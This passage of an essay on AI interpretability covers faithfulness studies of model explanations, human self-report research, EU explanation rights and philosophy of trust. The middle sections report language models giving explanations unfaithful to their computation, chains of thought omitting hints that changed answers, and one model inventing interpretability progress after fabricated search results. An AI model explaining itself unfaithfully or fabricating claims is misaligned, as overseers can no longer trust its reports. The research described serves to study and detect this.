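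Familiar concepts still matter, because people use them to learn new ones, as doctors could with bacterial ulcers. The grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero's moves because they already understood chess well, and a beginner would probably have learned nothing from the same puzzles. Whether a concept is learnable therefore depends on who is learning it and how long they have. A radiologist might be able to spend a month learning to see a pattern that a network had found in scans, but most patients couldn't.

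The weaker requirement would become almost empty if "could" had no limits, since its defenders could always blame a failure on poor teaching. Researchers need ways to test it, and they could extend the chess experiment in several ways:

- **Add a comparison group.** Some learners would study equally good examples that don't share the concept. If they improved just as much on the new puzzles, the concept would not explain the improvement.
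- **Include near misses.** Learners would have to say when the concept *doesn't* apply, so that a general preference for odd moves would lower their scores.
- **Change the network.** Researchers would strengthen or suppress the concept inside the network and ask learners to predict what it would do. Success would be evidence that the learners had acquired the network's concept and not just another one that gives similar answers.
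- **Have the learners teach.** If they could pass the concept on to other people without the network's help, it would have become a human concept in the ordinary sense.

It is harder to show that people can't learn a concept. Suppose a simple network keeps improving as it trains on a set of examples, but people who study the same examples don't improve. The examples must contain enough information for the network to learn from, so the difficulty probably lies with the people or how they are studying. If they still failed with different teachers, memory aids and much more time, researchers would have good reason to suspect that people couldn't learn the concept.

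One expert's failure to adopt a concept is weak evidence that people can't learn it. Priestley, an excellent chemist who knew Lavoisier's arguments well, defended phlogiston until he died in 1804, yet children now learn about oxygen at school.

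## Models that explain themselves in words

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They then traced the model's computation with the same kind of graph they used for the Dallas question, and found that it had used a different method. Its explanation had seemed to meet the demand for familiar principles, since anyone who can do column addition can follow it.

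The graph has two parallel paths. One estimates the sum. A feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to pick the right one. Here it is 95, the closest to 92.

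In the school method, the last digits have to come first because the tens column needs the carried 1. In the traced method, the two paths work in parallel, and the estimate takes the place of the tens column. The one correct part of the model's explanation is that it relies on a memorised sum of 6 and 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for that sum active in quite different texts, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives the volume's publication year, 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which is good evidence that such features do arithmetic.

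The graphs are incomplete, so the part they leave out could include a carrying step, but the two paths account for the answer without one. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while backpropagation produced the circuits that do the adding. The model's explanation is plausible and describes a correct way to add, but it is not faithful to how the model computed the answer.

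### Hints that go unmentioned

Claude's explanation came after its answer, so it could not have helped to produce it. Language models can also write out their reasoning first, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*. Developers train *reasoning models* to do this at length. Each word becomes part of the input for the words that follow, so the text may really contribute to the answer. Researchers can test whether it leaves out something important without looking inside the network:

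1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. They keep the cases in which the answer changes to match the hint.
4. They count how many chains of thought in those cases mention the hint.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, 50 of its answers change to match the hint, and its chain of thought mentions the hint in 10 of those 50 cases. That is 20 percent of the cases where the hint seems to have mattered. A few of the 50 answers might have changed anyway, because answers can vary between runs.

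Turpin and colleagues used cues in this way in 2023. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), they showed that a chain of thought can rationalise an answer that came from a superficial cue. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues altered the chains themselves by cutting them short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing them. Models could still reach the correct answer, and in those cases the answer can't have depended much on the text. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* attributes to Parcalabescu and Frank the objection that tests like these measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how it works internally.

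In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried the hint test on reasoning models, using hints that pointed to wrong answers. Wrong hints make the results easier to interpret because a model is less likely to choose the hinted answer on its own. *Reasoning for No Reason* reports that the hints influenced the models' answers, but the models often did not mention the hints in their chains of thought.

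Reasoning models may still explain their answers more faithfully than ordinary ones. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested both kinds on MMLU, a standard set of exam questions. When a cue had influenced its answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for an ordinary DeepSeek model. They call the increase promising, though R1 still often left out the cue. Part of the difference may come from reward models, separate networks that developers often use to score a model's responses during training. In a further experiment, training with a reward model seemed to make responses less faithful, so this training may make a model's explanations worse evidence of how it reached its answers.

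The results also depend heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to R1. R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time, but helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. Testing only harmful hints would have suggested that R1's reasoning left out almost nothing.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without artificially inserted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions. Suppose we ask whether one river is longer than another, then swap the rivers in a separate conversation, and the model answers yes both times with a different argument for each. Either argument might convince us on its own, but together they suggest that the answers come from something else, perhaps a tendency to answer yes. The study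 found that reasoning models are generally more faithful in this respect too, but not entirely.

### Whether written reasoning counts as an explanation

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning can mislead people and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. The hint experiments support the claim that it is not sufficient, because a chain of thought can read well and still omit what changed the answer. It is also not necessary, since researchers worked out how a small network adds numbers modulo 113 even though that network can't produce written reasoning.

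Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A network combines many influences at once, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of text that has to leave some of them out. They found that many chains of thought that failed the hint test on multi-step questions passed other tests of faithfulness. In some models, more than half did. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed more computation to produce their answers.

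The distinction between incomplete and false explanations is reasonable, but an incomplete explanation can mislead people just as badly. Suppose a hint changes a model's answer from B to C, and its chain of thought gives reasons for C without mentioning the hint. Even if every sentence in the chain of thought is true, a reader would wrongly think the model would have answered C without the hint.

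The case for written reasoning is stronger for tasks that a model can't do without it. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform one after another before it produces the next word. To go further, it has to write down intermediate results and use them as input. It can follow a hint without doing this, so a model that omits hints might still have to write out most of a long calculation. In a 2025 post cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at the evaluation group METR took the similar view that chains of thought may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness".

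Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by editing that reasoning. Suppose a model works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by writing 21, then 42, then 49. Researchers change the 21 to 31 and let the model continue. If it now writes 62 and 69, it is using the written numbers to compute the answer. If it still arrives at 49, it must be getting the answer some other way.

A successful edit is evidence only about the steps we edited. A model that assesses loans might need to write out a long calculation of an applicant's debts, yet reject the applicant because of a postcode that the calculation never mentions. The text also wouldn't explain how the model added 4 and 17, just as Claude's explanation didn't show how it added 36 and 59.

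### What a model can put into words

Some of these omissions may occur because the model can't report the relevant information. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) investigated which internal representations Anthropic's models can put into words. For each word or piece of a word in a model's vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues calculated a direction in the network's activity. Activity along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the word, immediately or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts so that it would not depend on any one text.

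In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The direction for "soccer" was active just before the model answered "Soccer", and when they swapped this direction for the one for "rugby", it answered "Rugby". This is not very surprising, because they had defined the directions by their effect on words. In a second, more informative test, they found representations of concepts by another method and split each into a part made up of these word directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the representation's variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder. Most of what the network represents about a concept therefore seems to have little direct effect on what it reports.

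The clearest example involves the length of a line. The researchers gave the model passages with line breaks at a regular width and set it three tasks. In each, they also swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. These are the results for one passage:

| Task | Number words among the strongest directions | Response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
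| Continue the passage | None | Breaks the line at about the right place | Breaks it at the same place |
| Give the length of a line | At 20 positions in the text | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

All three tasks require information about length, but the model can break lines without representing the length in a form it can report. That form appears when a question requires it. So a model's ability to report a line's length doesn't show that it used the same representation to decide where to break the line.

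Intermediate results can sometimes be put into words. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, the directions for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order through its layers, so a report that included 21 and 42 could be accurate. The features that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59 are harder to put into words, because no single word means "a sum near 92". These findings come from different models and methods, but together they suggest that a model may report what it worked out more reliably than how it did so.

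The experiments also support the case for reasoning in writing. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active word directions while Sonnet 4.5 solved school maths problems. Its performance fell much less when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer directly. They take this to mean that the written text replaces some of what the model would otherwise have to represent internally.

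A model may also omit something it could have reported. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them in its response and described interpretability progress that it had made up. The directions for "fake", "injection" and "fraud" were prominent inside the network at the time, but the response did not reveal this.

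The method can't show that an explanation is complete. It works best for concepts that have a one-word name, and some of its readings make no sense to the researchers. A well-practised process may also bypass these directions, as the process for line breaks did. For this reason, Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the directions would be enough to catch a model's harmful plans.

### People's reports of their own reasons

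People are often wrong about their own reasons too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier wandered past and set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Asked how they thought of it, many said that it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees.

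After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned Maier's hint. Some participants had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had established did not help. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the real hint had played any part.

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

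Another study suggests where such explanations come from. Students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", which were meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 percent. Students who named Tide said that it was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson also described the experiment to people who had not taken part, and asked them to guess which cues would have an effect. These guesses resembled the participants' reports, and neither matched the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by judging which causes are plausible, and are right when a plausible cause happens to be the real one.

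Claude's description of column addition fits this pattern. Anyone told that somebody had added 36 and 59 would probably guess that they had carried the 1. Researchers could make the same comparison for other explanations by giving a second model only the question and the answer, and asking it how the first model reached that answer. If the two explanations matched, the first model's explanation could still be true, but it would not be evidence that the model has special access to its own workings.

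The evidence about people has limits. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they were not good at predicting which factors would matter. The cues they tested may have been only one cause among several, so a student who named a different cause may have been partly right. They also accepted that people might do better with training, or if interrupted in the middle of a decision. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, nearly thirty years later, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because it was perhaps the most cited article in recent research on consciousness but no experimental programme was continuing its work.

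The comparison with people does excuse models from some criticism. False explanations need not be lies, and neural networks aren't alone in giving them. It's also unreasonable to expect a few sentences to record everything that influenced an answer, since people can't do this either. But people's mistakes in explaining themselves don't make a model's explanation better evidence of how the model works, whether or not we think AI should meet a higher standard.

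Researchers also have less excuse for accepting a model's explanation without testing it than for accepting a person's. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare students who had memorised the word pairs with others who hadn't, because they couldn't make a student forget the pairs and choose again. Researchers can give a model the same question with and without a hint, as many times as they like, and compare its explanation with what changed the answer.

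## Reasons owed to the people affected, and whether reliability is enough

Even a faithful explanation of a refused loan may not help the applicant judge whether the refusal was fair. Under the fifth definition of interpretability, an explanation succeeds when the person affected can see which principle the decision-maker applied and judge whether it is a good one. A principle here is a norm, for example that lenders may consider people's past debts but not their religion.

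### A refusal with nothing hidden

Suppose the imaginary lender with the midnight penalty has published its formula and lends to anyone who scores at least 5. Nadia, an invented applicant, gets this result:

| Part of the score | Points | What Nadia could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Six years at her address | +12 | Whether the lender has the right date |
| One missed payment | −5 | Whether she really missed it |
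| Form completed after midnight | −3 | Whether this should count at all |
| Total | 4 | |

Nadia has a complete account of the mechanism. She can check the sum and see that she would have scored 7 if she had applied in the afternoon. But the midnight penalty is still nonintuitive. The lender might be able to explain it by showing that 6 percent of its after-midnight applicants fail to repay, compared with 4 percent of the others.

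Nadia, a nurse who gets home at midnight, might still object to losing points because other people who apply at that hour are less reliable. Even a full description of the formula doesn't settle whether a lender may treat her this way. To justify refusing her, someone has to defend the rule.

This definition doesn't require the rule to be good. A lender that openly refused people because of their religion would have given them an explanation they could assess and reject. However, the rule has to be the one the lender applied. If the lender mentioned only Nadia's missed payment, she would be judging a respectable rule while the doubtful one went unchallenged.

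### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a real refusal in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified only as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information.

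The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it didn't have to tell CK anything more. It had already given her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found this insufficient, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, considered that the company had done enough. When CK challenged the city, the Administrative Court in Vienna found signs that the company's information was false. That information indicated that her credit standing was very good, but the actual assessment had rated her unable to afford €10 a month.

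An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK needed at least four things: the personal data that went into her score, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check these, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

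The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The right exists mainly so that they can give their view of the decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company can't avoid explaining a calculation just because it is complicated. It also had to explain why the actual assessment of CK differed from the result it had given her.

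The court ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. It held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which normally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Nadia, for example, would have got her loan if she had applied before midnight, if she had never missed a payment, or if she had lived at her address for a seventh year. A company can find this out by running its model again with altered data, so even a lender that uses an opaque neural network could provide such explanations. But a network with thousands of inputs would give the lender thousands of possible changes to choose from. A lender that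 wanted to avoid an argument could tell Nadia about the seventh year at her address and not mention the time she applied.

In the ruling, "principles" means the criteria the company actually followed, which is narrower than its meaning in the fifth definition. The court found support for the word in the Polish version of the GDPR, which uses a term translatable as "principles" where the English has "logic". The company must describe those criteria truthfully and clearly, but the explanation need not show that they are good. The ruling therefore gives people the first half of what the fifth definition requires, which they can use to argue about the second half. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise says the explanation must enable people to understand and challenge the decision.

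### The right in the AI Act, and when it starts

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides another right to an explanation. The European Commission's original proposal gave no individual rights to people affected by AI systems, as AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) points out. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation that had called for the right, wants it to enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively.

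Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of almost any kind of high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, that person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The leasing industry body Leaseurope notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Unlike the GDPR right in CK's case, Article 86 can apply even if a human employee makes the final decision.

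The right in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the original start date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. A set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus entered into force days earlier, on 27 July, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes it as delaying key obligations. But the final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) leaves the wording of Article 86 unchanged and keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general start date. It postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, which for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 86*, based on the amended Act, places the right in Chapter IX.

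It is less clear whether someone refused a loan today can use Article 86, which covers only high-risk systems. The postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no system has that status until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Annex III already identifies the systems, and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to.

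Two other provisions could limit the right in practice. Organisations will have to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make decisions about them, but this duty (tracked in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*) has been postponed. Until it takes effect, people may not know that they have anything to ask about. The amended Act also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030, but private lenders have no such deadline. Read literally, the exemption also covers Article 86, so a lender could keep using an old scoring system and never owe anyone the explanation that article requires.

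### Explanation as a means of standing up for oneself

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a moral right to explanations, whatever the law says. Her argument starts from people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests and values to decision-makers and to further them within an institution. People need this ability because institutions such as employers, banks and welfare offices have great power over their lives.

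People can advocate for themselves both before and after a decision. If Nadia knows in advance that the lender penalises missed payments, she can make sure to pay on time. If the lender has already refused her because its record wrongly shows a missed payment, she can have the record corrected, but she needs to know how the lender applied its rules to her as well as the rules themselves. To object to the midnight penalty, she needs to know what is supposed to justify it. Vredenburgh thinks the interest in self-advocacy is important enough to ground a right to explanations that set out the rules and the reasons for them.

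This argument is attractive partly because it determines what a good explanation would contain. Neither an accurate list of a network's weights nor a soothing story that didn't match the lender's real rule would help Nadia advocate for herself.

Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, objects that the kind of explanation that would serve the purposes of a right to explanation may be difficult or even impossible to extract from automated systems. A neural network might have no rule that anyone could state, let alone a rule adopted for a reason. She suggests that we judge automated decisions by their outcomes instead. A regulator could check whether a lender's refusals were accurate and whether they fell unfairly on some groups. This might protect applicants better than sending each of them an explanation that few would have the time or expertise to use.

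A defender of the right could accept that the explanation is sometimes impossible and conclude that institutions shouldn't use such systems for these decisions. This is close to Rudin's position on high-stakes decisions, although her reasons were mostly about accuracy and error. If the system is much better than the alternatives, giving it up would mean worse decisions overall. But Taylor's proposal has a drawback too, because good outcomes overall don't help an individual whose case went wrong. An audit might find that Dun & Bradstreet's assessments were correct 98 percent of the time, and CK would still have no way to show that she was among the other 2 percent. Outcome checks can't fully replace individual explanations, because they protect people against different failures.

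### Whether interpretability is only a means

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan gives a more general reason for doubting that people need interpretable models. She argues first that the word has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, so it is a poor guide to solving problems. She then argues that it is a mistake to treat interpretability as the goal. People who complain about a black box usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, which they may be able to get in other ways.

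Discrimination is a good case for her argument. Suppose a regulator sends a lender's scoring system 1,000 pairs of invented applications that are identical except that one applicant is a man and the other a woman. In 80 pairs the system accepts only the man, and in 5 it accepts only the woman. This is strong evidence that the system treats women worse. The test would miss a system that ignored sex but penalised career breaks, which more women than men take, but the regulator could also look for that by comparing men's and women's real refusal rates. Neither test requires the regulator to understand how the system works.

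Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, lists many such further ends, including accountability, legal compliance, finding faults and detecting bias. He agrees that interpretability isn't always necessary, for example when mistakes have little effect, but adds that people can value understanding for its own sake, as scientists often do. Krishnan's argument doesn't apply to someone who wants to know how a network recognises a disease purely out of curiosity about the disease.

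Her argument also depends on what "justification" means. It can mean good grounds for believing an output, which a test may provide without any interpretation. It can also mean a reason for treating a person in a certain way. Nadia can't judge the midnight rule without knowing it exists, so she is asking in part for an account of the rule. A certificate of accuracy might give her grounds for believing the output, but it wouldn't give her that account. Even so, she needs very little interpretation. Three lines of arithmetic are enough, and an account of every transistor in the lender's computer would add nothing.

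### A record of reliable results

Philosophers who call themselves reliabilists think that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People were justified in trusting their eyes long before anyone understood how eyes work. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations that are too complex for anyone to follow. Their *computational reliabilism* holds that people can justifiably trust the results of a simulation if it is a reliable process, even if it remains opaque. They identify four sources of evidence that it is reliable:

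- **Verification and validation.** Researchers check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** They check whether the results hold up when they change the model's assumptions.
- **A history of use.** Earlier successes and failures show what the method can and can't do.
- **Expert knowledge.** People who know the subject judge whether the model and its results make sense.

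Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) later extended the argument to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* Shen (2022) defends a similar view in *Trust in AI*, arguing that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust in an AI system, and that people instead need to be able to run the system whenever they like and see what it does. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and people with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first but gradually come to rely on the device.

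On this account, trust always concerns a particular "contract", which specifies a task, the kind of data the system will face and what counts as success. If people have plenty of data from the conditions of use, they can measure directly whether the system meets the contract. If they don't, as can happen when the system moves to a new hospital, they have to infer from other evidence how it will behave.

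Suppose a network looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. In trials at one hospital, it flags 90 percent of patients who have pneumonia and wrongly flags 10 percent of those who don't. A second hospital, where pneumonia is rarer, then starts to use it. Unknown to anyone, the network has learned to look for a small label that the first hospital's portable scanner prints on its images. Staff used that scanner for patients who were too ill to move, so the label was a good sign of pneumonia. The second hospital's scanner prints no label, and without it the network flags only 60 percent of pneumonia cases. For every 1,000 patients, the results are:

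| | Have pneumonia | Correctly flagged | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 300 | 270 | 30 | 70 | 79% |
| Second hospital, if the network worked as well as before | 50 | 45 | 5 | 95 | 32% |
| Second hospital, without the label | 50 | 30 | 20 | 95 | 24% |

John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on images from outside hospitals. The networks could also identify very accurately which hospital system an image came from.

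The second row of the table shows that an alarm can become much less trustworthy even if the network works exactly as before. Doctors can predict this part of the problem from the local rate of pneumonia, without knowing anything about the network. The label is a harder problem, because the trials did not reveal it.

A careful computational reliabilist would ask the second hospital for a new validation, because a history of success at one hospital is only one of the view's four sources of evidence. The second hospital could run the network alongside its doctors without acting on the results. After 1,000 patients, the network would have found only 30 of 50 cases, which is far too few to blame on bad luck. Krishnan could recommend the same trial, since the hospital's goal is correct diagnosis and the trial protects that goal without any interpretation of the network.

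This is a good answer, but it doesn't entirely remove the difficulty. Every use of a system is new in some way. The second hospital also has different wallpaper, and nobody would repeat a trial because of that. To decide when an old record still counts, people need some idea of which differences matter to the network. The process has an excellent record if it is described as "reading chest X-rays", but hardly any record if it is described as "reading chest X-rays without the label". Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such descriptions the *generality problem* for reliabilism, and the record itself can't solve it here.

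A researcher who discovered that the network relied on the label could predict the failure before the second hospital scanned any patients. They might confirm that reliance by covering the label and watching the output change, which tests behaviour and needs no access to the network's weights. But someone has to think of covering the label rather than something else in the image, and looking inside the network might give them the idea. In practice, testing and interpretation often work together like this, and they can be hard to separate.

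Shen accepts some of these benefits. Interpretability can reduce how much data people need, and it can help when they can't state in advance exactly what they want from a system. But it can also create a second problem of trust, because people must then decide whether to believe the explanation. The second hospital might have skipped its trial if it had seen a misleading saliency map that highlighted the lungs. An interpretable model that performs poorly may also deserve less trust than an opaque one that performs well.

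Even if a model were perfectly reliable, people would still have to decide what to do with its results. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that trust involves deciding to accept an output and act on it, and that this decision depends on people's goals, resources and attitude to risk as well as on the evidence. An alarm that is right a third of the time may justify ordering another scan but not operating. Páez thinks the decision still depends on these factors when the user also receives a clear post hoc explanation. Durán and Jongsma likewise concede that the trustworthiness of a result is not enough to justify a doctor in acting on it.

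Reliability is nevertheless a better substitute for reasons in medicine than in lending. Patients and doctors both want the correct diagnosis, so evidence that the network usually gets it right matters to both. But Nadia and the lender disagree about what the rule should be. If the lender proved that its formula predicts repayment very reliably, she could accept the proof and still think the formula should not penalise nurses.

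### Whether people get away with less

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues (2019) suspect that critics of opaque AI are using a double standard. They argue that regulators may expect more openness from algorithms than is necessary or helpful, perhaps because regulators overestimate how open human decision-makers are. People's reports of their own reasons are often unreliable, and no one expects a loan officer to describe the brain activity behind a decision.

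Zerilli and colleagues base their alternative on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means explaining behaviour by beliefs, goals and reasons. A loan officer might say, "I refused the application because the applicant had missed two payments and seemed unlikely to repay." We normally accept this as the right *kind* of justification, even when we doubt that it is true. They think explanations of algorithmic decisions should take a similar form rather than describe the system's internal architecture.

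This fits the fifth definition, since Nadia needs the lender's reasons more than a description of how its model works internally. It also fits the ruling in CK's case that a description of every step is not a sufficient explanation. But describing an opaque network in terms of reasons is risky if nobody has checked what it responds to. For example, someone might explain that the pneumonia network flagged a patient because it detected fluid in the lungs, when it had responded to a label.

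In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard, arguing that algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation. They also discuss what this means for areas such as automated transport. A self-driving car illustrates why someone might want this. If a human driver hits a pedestrian and says they didn't see her in the dark, we roughly know what this means, because we have similar eyes and know when they fail. If a car's network classified the pedestrian as a shadow, we don't know whether it would do the same at noon, or only with people in grey coats. We have to learn more about how the network works before we can tell what else might go wrong.

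Scale is another reason to expect more from algorithms than from people. A loan officer with an odd prejudice might affect a few hundred applicants a year, and rejected applicants can try another branch. The same prejudice in a scoring company's software could affect everyone whose bank uses the scores. Software's explanations are also easier to check than a person's, as the hint experiments on language models showed.

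None of these reasons supports an unlimited demand for transparency. If a hospital rejects a network because nobody can explain it, and relies instead on doctors who make more mistakes, patients are worse off. Zerilli and colleagues are right that we should compare an AI system with the people who would otherwise do the job, not with an imaginary decision-maker whose reasoning is fully transparent. But that comparison has to include how the errors arise and how many people they affect. Algorithms can be worse than people in both respects even when they make fewer mistakes.

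European law already applies a double standard to automated and human decisions. If an employee of the phone company had read CK's file and refused her the contract without any automated assessment, neither the GDPR right in her case nor Article 86 would have entitled her to an explanation. Someone who thinks people deserve reasons for decisions that affect them could object to this too, and the remedy would be to require reasons from the employee as well.
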